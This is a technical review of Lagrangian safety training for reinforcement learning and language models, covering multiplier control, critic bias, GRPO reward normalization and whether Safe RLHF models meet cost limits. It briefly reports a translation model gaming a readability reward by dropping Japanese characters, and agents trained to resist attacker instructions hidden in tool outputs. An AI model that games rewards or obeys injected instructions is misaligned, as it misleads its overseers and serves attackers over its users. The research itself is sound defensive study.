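A critic's errors can do more harm if its predictions also determine λ. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to reach goals and avoid hazards using only camera images, with separate critics for reward and cost. At first they followed earlier work and updated λ using the cost critic's average prediction, but the critic was so biased that the robots couldn't learn safe policies.

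Their limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. If, for example, the critic's predictions are 5 too low, λ stops rising when the true average cost is 30, because the critic predicts 25, and the policy is still over the limit. If λ depends on measured costs instead, a biased critic can still distort the policy update, but λ keeps rising until the true average meets the limit.

Hogewind and colleagues tried established corrections for critic bias, but none worked. They attributed the bias to the robots' limited view, to learning from old data, and to value targets that relied on the critic's own prediction one step later. When they switched to the measured cost of each training episode, most of the robots learned to stay within the limit. They give no figures for the failed version, so the experiment supports using measured costs but does not show how large a bias must be to cause harm.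 Safe RLHF also uses measured costs, which come from its cost model.

Even with measured costs, the final policy was slightly over the limit in one of the six tasks. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate, from 0.000002 to 0.000006, made the policy considerably safer but lowered its reward. (The paper's appendix lists a rate of 0.0002, so anyone reproducing the result should check the code.) The excess therefore depended on how quickly the multiplier changed, and it occurred without a mixed critic.

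### Controlling the multiplier

The usual multiplier update adds up all past violations, with steps under the limit counting as negative. After a long period of high cost, λ can therefore stay high well after the policy has become safe. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel address this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* by treating the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. Engineers call the usual update integral control. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. A basic version of the rule is

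λ = max(0, K_P J + K_I ΣJ + K_D ΔJ),

where J is the current excess cost, ΣJ is its running total and ΔJ is its latest change. The three constants K set the strength of each term. If the cost is over the limit but falling quickly, ΔJ is negative and λ starts to come down before the policy reaches the limit.

The earlier example of a policy and multiplier that circle the solution shows how the proportional term helps. There, u is the policy's distance from the solution and w is the multiplier's, and the excess cost is −u. With a proportional strength of p, the policy responds to w − pu instead of w:

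uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + η(wₖ − puₖ).

This is the same equation as before, with p in place of κ, the strength of the pull towards the solution. If both are present, they add. With a pull of 0.05 and a multiplier step of 0.1, the last iterate spiralled outward. Adding a proportional strength of 0.1 raises the total to 0.15, and the last iterate then converges if the policy step is small.

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues achieved the best results at the time with PID control and found it less sensitive to its settings than the standard update. Later evidence is mixed. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite work suggesting that PID control often does no better than the standard update, and they point out that it adds settings to tune.

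A fast-reacting multiplier would also be harder for a mixed critic to track. Suppose K_P is 0.1 and the average cost of a batch has a standard error of 0.3, as in the earlier Safe RLHF estimate. Noise alone typically moves λ by about 0.03 from its noise-free value. If the true average cost falls by 3, the proportional term immediately lowers λ by 0.3, and a mixed critic needs many updates to catch up. Stooke and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate critics.

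*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them. The usual update and the PID update can be written as special cases of this controller. In simulations, the controller reduced oscillation during training.

### Quadratic penalties and a multiplier for every state

Zhang, Yang and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. For a single limit that the policy currently exceeds, the policy term becomes

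−λJ − (ρ/2)J²,

where ρ is the strength of the penalty. The slope of this expression with respect to J is −(λ + ρJ), so the policy acts as though the multiplier were λ + ρJ. The extra penalty thus works like the proportional term in PID control, and it responds to a violation before λ has had time to rise.

Their method aims for a stricter constraint than an average limit, using a neural network to predict a multiplier for every state the system might be in. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate safety weight for each prompt, which is closer to the original goal of making every response safe. But predicting multipliers with a network adds another source of instability. Raising the multiplier for a dangerous state can also raise it for safe states nearby, and later updates can erase a penalty that is still needed.

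To limit these problems, Zhang, Yang and colleagues train the network by regression. The target for each state is its old multiplier plus ρ times its predicted violation, or zero if that sum is negative. They also update the multipliers less often than the policy. In their experiments, training was more stable and achieved better safety and reward than existing methods.

The method must rely on a critic to estimate the violation in each state, an arrangement similar to the one that failed for Hogewind and colleagues. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use two cost critics and take the higher prediction to avoid underestimating danger. Such a correction may work only in some tasks, so its success does not mean that critic bias is harmless in general.

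Their convergence proof also does not apply to language models. It assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, and that the reward is concave and the constraint function convex in the policy. These assumptions rule out the poor local optima in which a large network can get stuck.

### Adaptive and fixed weights

A simpler alternative is to fix the weights, which removes lag bias completely, but good weights are hard to find. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty weights for each rule in a navigation task. With two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met every rule and performed well. With three rules, none of the 343 did.

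*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) similarly reports that a policy with learned multipliers had smaller and less frequent violations than policies with fixed ones. In both studies, however, the result depends partly on which fixed values the researchers tried, because a better value between two of them could have changed the comparison.

The benchmark by Spoor and colleagues addresses this problem by measuring the trade-off between reward and cost as λ varies, then comparing automatic updates with the best achievable trade-off. This is a more demanding test than comparing them with a few arbitrary fixed weights. Running the benchmark with both critic designs could also help detect lag bias. At a fixed λ, neither design has an outdated weight to correct, so any extra loss with a mixed critic under automatic updates would suggest that the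 movement of λ caused it.

### Applying these results to language models

The control experiments make lag bias a credible risk for a language model trained with a mixed critic, but they can't show how large the bias would be, partly because its size depends on the timing of costs. In the simplified model, a fraction 1 − ℓʲ of a mixed critic's delay carries over to the average policy update, where j is the number of steps between an action and its cost.

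In battery control, an action can push a voltage outside its limits within the same five-minute step. Then j = 0 and the critic's delay has no effect on that cost. With ℓ = 0.95, the value Huang and colleagues use, 46% of the delay affects a cost one hour later. A language model's cost score arrives only at the end of the response, so the figure for a token with 100 others after it was 99%. For the same outdated critic, the control task could therefore show much less bias than a long response.

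By contrast, the policies in the methods of Roy and colleagues and Hogewind and colleagues learn directly from the critics' predictions, without GAE. If these methods used a mixed critic, the critic's full delay would affect the policy, even for immediate costs.

The length of training also matters. Huang and colleagues train for 2,000 simulated days and start all multipliers at zero. The published training curve for the first round of Safe RLHF covers about 300 steps, with λ starting at 1. A long run gives a mixed critic time to adjust after λ settles, whereas a short run might end before the critic has adjusted. But a policy trained from scratch may need much larger changes in λ than a language model that has already learned to answer most prompts safely.

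The KL penalty in language model training also has a damping effect, because it pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference. Huang and colleagues instead use a KL target for the size of each policy update, which slows the policy down without pulling it back. Their multipliers may move differently for that reason alone.

A power-grid simulator can calculate directly whether a voltage is outside its limits, but a cost model only estimates whether a response is harmful and can be wrong.

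## Mixing rewards before normalization in training without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic, so it has no lag bias. But it divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which depends on λ if the scores contain λ. In that case, changing λ can affect training in ways that don't follow from the Lagrangian.

### How GRPO replaces the critic

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response i receives one score Sᵢ. Its advantage is

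Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − S̄)/σ_S,

where S̄ is the group's average score and σ_S is its standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

The simplest Lagrangian version uses the score R − λC with the current λ, so the group's average reflects a change in λ immediately.

Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the update at full strength when the scores barely differ. Suppose half the answers in a group are the full answer from the earlier example and half are the cautious one. The full answer's advantage is 1 at λ = 0.5 and −1 at λ = 2. It is also −1 at λ = 1.01, where the two scores differ by only 0.03. The update therefore flips at full strength when λ crosses 1, instead of shrinking gradually to zero as λ approaches 1. This is awkward because λ should settle near 1 if the policy needs both answers to meet its limit exactly. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient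 Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes more generally that when the components of a score offset each other, the shared standard deviation can fall towards zero and turn noise into disproportionately large advantages.

### Normalizing before or after mixing

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining GRPO with multipliers. Each cost C_k is 1 if a response breaks rule k and 0 otherwise, so a limit on the average cost is a limit on how often the policy breaks the rule. The reward has weight λ_R, each cost has weight λ_k, and the weights always sum to 1.

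One way is to mix first. Training forms the score

S = λ_R R − ∑λ_k C_k

and then normalizes it. The other way is to normalize first. Training converts the reward and each cost to standardized values Z, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by that component's own standard deviation, and then computes

A = λ_R Z_R − ∑λ_k Z_k.

The paper calls these "scalarized rewards" and "scalarized advantages", and recommends the second.

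To compare the two, Girgis and colleagues rewrite the mixed-first advantage in terms of the standardized values. The effective weight of cost k turns out to be

λ_k σ_k/σ_S,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that cost within the group. For example, give the reward and a single cost equal weights of 0.5, and suppose they are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Then σ_S = √(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.502. The reward's effective weight is 0.5/0.502, or about 0.995, and the cost's is 0.05/0.502, or about 0.10. Normalizing first keeps both weights at 0.5.

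The paper's main theorem describes how the update for a fixed group responds to a small change in one multiplier. Raising one weight lowers the others in both designs, since the weights add up to 1. When mixing comes first, the change also alters σ_S by an amount that depends on how the mixed score covaries with each component. Girgis and colleagues conclude that changing one multiplier can alter the relative contributions of the reward and the other constraints.

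### What the shared denominator changes

This conclusion is too strong within one group. The mixed-first update is the ordinary Lagrangian update for that group divided by σ_S, which is positive, so the division changes the update's size but not its direction. The extra term in the theorem is likewise a multiple of the update. In the example, the reward outweighs the cost ten to one because it varies ten times as much, and it would do so even without normalization.

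Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) prove in *CorrGRPO* that, in general, replacing one shared denominator with another preserves the direction of each group's reward-driven gradient, even with clipping. The replacement can change how much each group contributes to the batch and how strong the reward is relative to the KL penalty, whose coefficient stays the same.

Mixing first can weight the reward and costs incorrectly because groups differ in which of them vary. Suppose every response in a group has the same cost. Only the reward varies, so σ_S = λ_R σ_R, and dividing by σ_S cancels λ_R. The reward then has an effective weight of 1, even if λ_R has fallen to 0.01. If every response has the same reward instead, a single varying cost also has an effective weight of 1, however small its multiplier is. The multipliers affect the balance only in groups where both the reward and a cost vary.

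Such groups can be uncommon. If every prompt had a violation rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 responses would contain no violation. In those groups, mixing first would give the reward full weight regardless of λ_R, while normalizing first would keep the reward's weight at λ_R. That is a good reason to prefer normalizing first, though the theorem suggests a different one.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation reweights prompts even with a single reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, GRPO weights an improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A prompt the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets about five times the weight of one it solves half the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, weights them equally.

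A third option is to mix the rewards first and then divide by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which would preserve the Lagrangian's balance both within and between prompts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) includes batch-level normalization in its comparisons. Girgis and colleagues tested neither this option nor Dr. GRPO, so their experiments cannot show that each component needs its own normalization.

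### What normalizing first changes

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing first does not preserve the original Lagrangian objective. For example, if a group has only two kinds of answer, full and cautious, and the full answer has both the higher reward and the higher cost, then the standardized reward and the standardized cost are identical, and the advantage is (λ_R − λ_C)Z_R. The update therefore favours the cautious answer whenever the cost has more weight than the reward, no matter how much reward that answer loses on that prompt.

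Suppose caution lowers the cost by 3 on each of two prompts, but lowers the reward by 3 on the first and by only 0.3 on the second. If the cost has half the reward's weight, the Lagrangian favours the full answer on the first prompt and the cautious answer on the second. Normalizing the reward and cost separately before mixing them favours the full answer on both. The multiplier can still rise until the average cost meets the limit, but it no longer trades reward against cost at the same rate on every prompt, so the policy may lose more helpfulness than the limit requires.

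The limit and the policy update also use different measures of harm. In large groups, the formula for a single 0-or-1 reward applies to a 0-or-1 cost too, so the policy responds to 2 arcsin √q, where q is a prompt's violation rate, while the multiplier responds to the average of q.

Neither order gives the policy a cost signal when all the responses in a group are equally safe or equally harmful, because subtracting the average leaves zero. A model that always answered some kind of request harmfully would push λ up, but the higher λ would have no cost differences to weight in those groups until a safer response appeared.

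A learned cost model rarely gives exactly equal scores, which creates the opposite problem. Four responses with costs of −4.1, −4, −4 and −3.9 are well within the harmless range. Normalizing costs before mixing gives their differences the same weight as those between costs of −6, 0, 0 and 6. Small errors in the cost model can then have as much influence as real differences in harm.

### The gridworld, driving and mathematics experiments

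Girgis and colleagues first trained a small policy to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. Lava covered 20% of the squares, and a battery ran down unless the policy stopped to recharge. The limits for stepping on lava and for a low battery were both 1%. Over five runs with groups of eight, normalizing before mixing let both rates rise towards their limits and gave steadier training. Mixing before normalizing drove both rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and the policy reached the goal less often.

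Mixing first therefore made the policy safer than the task required but reduced its reward. The cancellation of weights could explain this. The policy earns reward only at the goal, so early groups may contain no successes, and the costs then take full effect whatever their multipliers. Consistent with this explanation, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits in a test that mixed first with fixed weights.

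The driving experiment fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images and text. The main reward combined progress, comfort and similar measures. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, tests models on real scenes and on synthetic ones that start from a poor position. PPO-Lagrangian, the baseline with critics, used a separate value network with one output for the reward and one for each constraint.

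| | Limit | Starting model | PPO-Lagrangian | Mixing first | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision, real scenes | 99% | 95.3% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Within drivable area, real scenes | 99% | 78.9% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Correct driving direction, real scenes | 99% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Overall score, real scenes | – | 0.651 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
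| Overall score, synthetic scenes | – | 0.444 | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |

Normalizing first had the best overall score on real scenes, and PPO-Lagrangian had the best on synthetic ones. No method met all three limits on these test scenes. The results table does not include the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The value network predicted the reward and costs with separate outputs, so the comparison does not test mixed critics.

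The training curves show the effect of normalization more clearly. When mixing came first, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight approached zero, but the policy kept gaining progress along the route and stayed below the 99% target. When normalization came first, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress fell. Mixing first restores the reward to full strength in groups where every path stays within the rules, which would produce this pattern.

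The third experiment used school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and whole-number results. The targets for format and whole-number results were 99%, while the target for correctness depended on model size. One baseline was GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately but has no multipliers.

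| Correct answers on test problems | Training target | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Mixing first | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Normalizing the rewards before mixing them was more accurate than mixing first at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, mixing first produced answers of about 120 tokens, compared with about 257 for normalizing first, so mixing first favoured the length reward over correctness. Girgis and colleagues report that training met all the targets and describe the difference on the test problems as small, but every method missed its correctness target on those problems by about 4 to 26 percentage points.

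### Results with fixed weights

Researchers had already tried separate normalization without multipliers. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO's advantages correlate more strongly with rewards that vary more. For uncorrelated rewards in very large groups, each correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward, which gives 0.995 and 0.10 in the earlier example. Normalizing each reward separately makes the correlations equal, at 1/√K for K uncorrelated rewards.

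In one experiment, models learned to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model had stopped using Japanese characters, and its output scored high on readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. Normalizing each reward separately gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model judge preferred the translations of the model trained this way to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

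Dr. GRPO, which has no denominator, reached only 42.6%. This supports the view that much of the problem comes from the scales of the rewards rather than the shared denominator. In Lagrangian training, an adaptive multiplier, unlike fixed weights, can partly correct a difference in scale because it keeps rising while the cost exceeds its limit.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, raise a different objection to mixing first. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first response earns nothing, GRPO gives the second the same advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, which gives the second response 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both, and then normalizes the sums across the whole batch.

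They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using one reward for correctness and another for format, and averaged the results over five runs.

| | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation can thus make training with several rewards fail, though it may matter little with a single correctness reward. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.526 accuracy on GSM8K after 80 steps of standard GRPO, and 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs without length or standard-deviation normalization.

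Separate normalization does not guarantee that the weights control the outcome. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, even with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak response to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. A multiplier could have a similar problem, with the model barely responding over a wide range of λ and then changing suddenly.

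*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) adds that combining separately normalized advantages still implicitly weights the rewards, so conflicting goals can keep interfering with each other.

### Changing the denominator

CorrGRPO mixes the rewards before normalizing them and changes only the denominator. It replaces the standard deviation of the total reward with the square root of the sum of the correlations between all pairs of components, including each component's correlation with itself. Hu and colleagues compared CorrGRPO with GDPO in training models to write code. CorrGRPO had the higher average pass rate at all four model sizes, with 51.5% against 48.9% at 7 billion parameters, so a method can improve on GRPO without normalizing each reward separately.

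They also trained agents with equal rewards for completing a task and for resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. On one test that the agents had not trained on, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against a CorrGRPO agent with 7 billion parameters and 13.5% of the time against a GRPO agent. On the benchmark used for training, however, attacks succeeded 1.28% of the time against CorrGRPO and 0.26% against GRPO. CorrGRPO still had a better overall balance of usefulness and security there because it completed more tasks under attack.

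Multiplying a cost by a positive λ does not change its correlations, so the new denominator would not change with λ and could suit Lagrangian training. But if the reward and the weighted penalty conflict perfectly, as in the two-answer example, their correlations add up to zero and only a small added constant prevents division by zero. The experiments used fixed weights, so they don't show how the method behaves when λ changes during training.

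Another approach sets a minimum for the normalization denominator. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, trained a policy to run a hybrid vehicle for 3,605 steps and finish with its battery charge in a narrow range. They mixed the λ-weighted penalties into the reward, then normalized at each step by the larger of the standard deviation across 48 parallel runs and a floor proportional to the average size of the returns. The floor keeps advantages from becoming very large when all the runs have nearly the same result.

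Averaged over the last fifth of training and four random seeds, the policy ended within the range in 75.4% of runs, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. Both fell short of the 99% target. The new method also added rewards and penalties for the final battery charge after normalization, where the denominator could not shrink them, so the result does not isolate the effect of the floor. Rownak and colleagues did not verify the timescale separation that convergence proofs require, and the main multiplier stayed near its cap for most of training.

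### When a critic helps

Dropping the critic removes one source of error but introduces others. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that a group's average reward can be misleading on very hard and very easy prompts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer should have a standardized advantage of about 9.9. In a group of eight, its advantage is at most 2.6, because a single success raises the group's average to 12.5%. On very easy prompts, the advantage of a correct answer tends to be too high.

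*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The results suggest that the better choice depends on the batch size and the task. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often overtook versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's later predictions, and it matched versions that relied on them only lightly. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up.

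The critic's usefulness can also change during a run. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measure it by explained variance,

1 − Var(S − V)/Var(S),

where V is the critic's prediction and S is the final score. They prove that a critic reduces the variance of the advantages, compared with a group average, when this number is positive, and increases it when the number is negative. Their method, EVPO, checks the number for each group and uses the critic only when it is positive.

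| Success rate | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a puzzle game) | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake (a grid game) | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

PPO did much better than GRPO on the three tasks with many rounds of interaction, but GRPO did slightly better on mathematics. In the puzzle game, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. Training the critic alone for 200 steps first made learning faster and more stable. Adding noise to the predictions of a well-trained critic made the policy worse, which is good evidence that poor predictions hurt performance.

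These experiments had no changing multiplier, but the same measure could sometimes reveal lag in a mixed critic. In the earlier three-token example, λ was 1.2, but the critic's predictions implied a λ of 0.8. After the first token, the true scores were 2.8 and 3.4, while the critic predicted 3.2 and 2.6. The explained variance is −3, so EVPO would not have used the critic. At λ = 2 with the same delay, the explained variance is 0.84, and EVPO would have used it. The test therefore detects a lagging critic when λ is close to the value at which the ranking changes, but it can miss lag at other values.

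A well-designed critic can also reduce sampling. Qi and colleagues' critic matched or beat a group-based baseline on mathematics with only one response per prompt, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. Their method can also give the critic information hidden from the policy, such as a reference answer, because the critic is needed only during training. A developer could give a mixed critic the current λ in the same way, so that its prediction could change as soon as λ did. The critic would still have to learn the effect of λ from the values encountered in training.

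## Whether models trained with an adaptive multiplier meet their safety limit

Language models fine-tuned with an adaptive multiplier have become much safer than the models they started from, but it is harder to tell whether they met their safety limits. A limit applies to the average score from a cost model, while researchers usually report how many responses people judge harmful, or how often a judge prefers the new model to the old one.

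### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues started each training round after the first from the previous round's model. On a set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the third-round model, Beaver-v3. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, and some came from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful responses.

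Beaver-v3 was also more helpful. Judges compared different models' responses to the same prompt, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, a type of rating that comes from chess.

| Change in Elo score from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 | +363.86 |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 | +237.98 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means that judges prefer the higher-rated model about 80% of the time.

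The published curve of λ and average cost covers only the first round, when the limit was 0. λ fell once the smoothed cost met the limit, as it should. There is no such curve for the later rounds, when the limit was −3. A scatter plot of Beaver-v3's responses to the evaluation prompts can't show whether the model met the limit it trained under, although most of the responses have costs below zero. Those costs come from a different cost model, which Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds. Beaver-v3 also generated the plotted responses by always choosing the most likely next token, whereas training sampled tokens at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely ones more common.

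Other changes between rounds could also have made the model safer. Every round brought new preference data and new reward and cost models, and from the second round the prompts included red-team attacks on the latest model. In an experiment that holds more of this constant, Dai and colleagues took the first round's responses, collected a single overall preference for each pair, and used ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports Safe RLHF as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect, because the experiment also changed the labels.

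The PKU-SafeRLHF results show how much the data can matter. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three generations of Alpaca models and measured how often each new model beat its starting model on harmlessness.

| Harmlessness win rate over the starting model | Safe RLHF on BeaverTails data | Ordinary RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF data | Safe RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
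| Alpaca 2 | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

With Safe RLHF, changing the dataset raised the win rate by 3 to 30 percentage points. On the newer dataset, replacing ordinary RLHF with Safe RLHF added 0.4 to 6 points. Safe RLHF also had helpfulness win rates 3 to 6 points higher. These win rates compare each model with the starting model, so they don't measure the share of responses that remained harmful or the average cost.

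### Four ways to miss a limit

A model can remain unsafe after this kind of training for four different reasons:

- λ has not settled when training stops, and the average cost is still above the limit.
- The average cost meets the limit, but very safe responses offset harmful ones.
- The average over a sample of responses meets the limit, but the true average does not.
- The cost model gives low scores to harmful responses.

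A lagging critic could be one reason the average cost is still above the limit at the end of training. It is a poor explanation for problems with the cost estimate or the definition of the limit, because neither depends on the critic. A count of harmful responses is therefore weak evidence about lag bias unless the average cost is also known.

### When the multiplier has not settled

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive what happens if λ and the policy both reach their best values. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a fixed λ multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by

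exp((R − λC)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As λ rises, the average cost under this policy falls or stays the same. If some policy can beat the limit with room to spare, the best λ is either zero or a value at which the average cost exactly equals the limit. Their method uses this result without fine-tuning. It finds λ by binary search on a small set of prompts and then uses R − λC to choose among responses from an unchanged model.

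In fine-tuning, the policy only approaches the best policy for the current λ, and training may stop too early. In Safe RLHF-V, for example, a run that stopped while λ and the cost were still oscillating could have ended with the cost above or below the limit.

Ji and colleagues evaluated their final image-and-text models by having GPT-4o compare them with their starting models. Across three models and five test sets, the safety win rate ranged from 53.4% to 85.2% and averaged 68%, where 50% would mean no change. On Ji and colleagues' own test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a safety win rate of 57.9% when trained with Safe RLHF-V and 95.7% when trained with PPO on safety preferences alone. The Lagrangian objective does not reward extra safety once λ is zero, so a lower win rate is not in itself a failure. But the win rates do not show whether the final models met the cost limit on new prompts, and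 the results table does not include the spread between runs.

### Averages that hide harmful responses

A model that is sometimes severely harmful can meet a limit on average cost that a harmless model fails. Suppose nine of a model's ten responses have a cost of −5 and the tenth, which is severely harmful, has a cost of 20. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of −2. A harmless model whose responses all have a cost of −1 would fail the same limit.

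*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this problem "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe responses count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. In the example, the average of max(C, 0) is 2 for the model with the harmful response and 0 for the other. Requiring this average to be zero means requiring every response to be safe.

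In each training step, RePO separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Safe responses contribute only their reward advantages to the policy update. Unsafe responses contribute (Aʳ − λAᶜ)/(1 + λ), as in Safe RLHF but with both terms rescaled. λ then rises in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), up to a maximum, and never falls, so it is a growing penalty weight rather than an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The theory behind ordinary multipliers usually assumes that some policy can stay strictly below the limit, but no policy can do so here because the limit is zero and the average of max(C, 0) is never negative.

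The RePO experiments used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. Baselines included Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, once for helpfulness and once for safety, without reinforcement learning. The safety limit for RePO and Safe RLHF was 0.

| | Average cost | Unsafe according to the cost model | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
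|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| with SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B before training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| with SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| with RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The Llama3.2-3B model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 points below the limit, but the cost model used to calculate that average classified nearly a quarter of the responses as unsafe.

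The comparison with RePO is less clear because the two methods were trained with different settings. The Alpaca baseline was the model Dai and colleagues released. For Llama3.2-3B, the policy learning rate was 0.0000075 with RePO and 0.000003 with Safe RLHF. RePO also multiplied the reward term, but not the cost term, by 0.05, and the settings listed for Safe RLHF include no such scaling. Some of the difference in safety could therefore come from RePO's higher learning rate or smaller reward term.

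A separate test compared Safe RLHF with RePO by training Alpaca-7B, with five random seeds, on three sets of prompts. The starting model's average cost was above the limit on one set, near it on another and below it on the third. On the third set, nearly half the responses were unsafe, but Safe RLHF did not improve safety further because the average already met the limit. RePO kept reducing the number of unsafe responses, and in the last steps of training only a few in each batch of 128 were unsafe, compared with about a third with Safe RLHF.

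### Limiting the whole distribution of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. Its method, RAD, sorts the policy's costs and the reference model's costs separately from lowest to highest, then compares the two at each rank. If the policy's cost is no higher at any rank, the policy is no more likely than the reference model to produce high-cost responses.

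RAD does not enforce that condition directly. It requires cost reductions to average at least 10 across all ranks, but it counts any increase as zero. Suppose the lowest nine tenths of the costs fall by 12 and the highest tenth rise by 20. The reductions then average 10.8, so the policy passes, although its worst responses have become much worse. Its average cost has fallen by only 8.8, so it would have failed a limit that required the average to fall by 10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the ignored increases vanish, and say these typically approach zero near convergence.

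Giving more weight to the highest costs reduces this problem. For example, the CVaR version counts only the worst tenth of costs, so the policy above would fail. Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds each. They set the limit for Safe RLHF at −10 to match, because the reference model's average cost was about 0. The table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model classified as safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each model's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

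| Which costs count most | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF, average cost | 93% | – | – |
| All equally | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Those near the 90th percentile (VaR) | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
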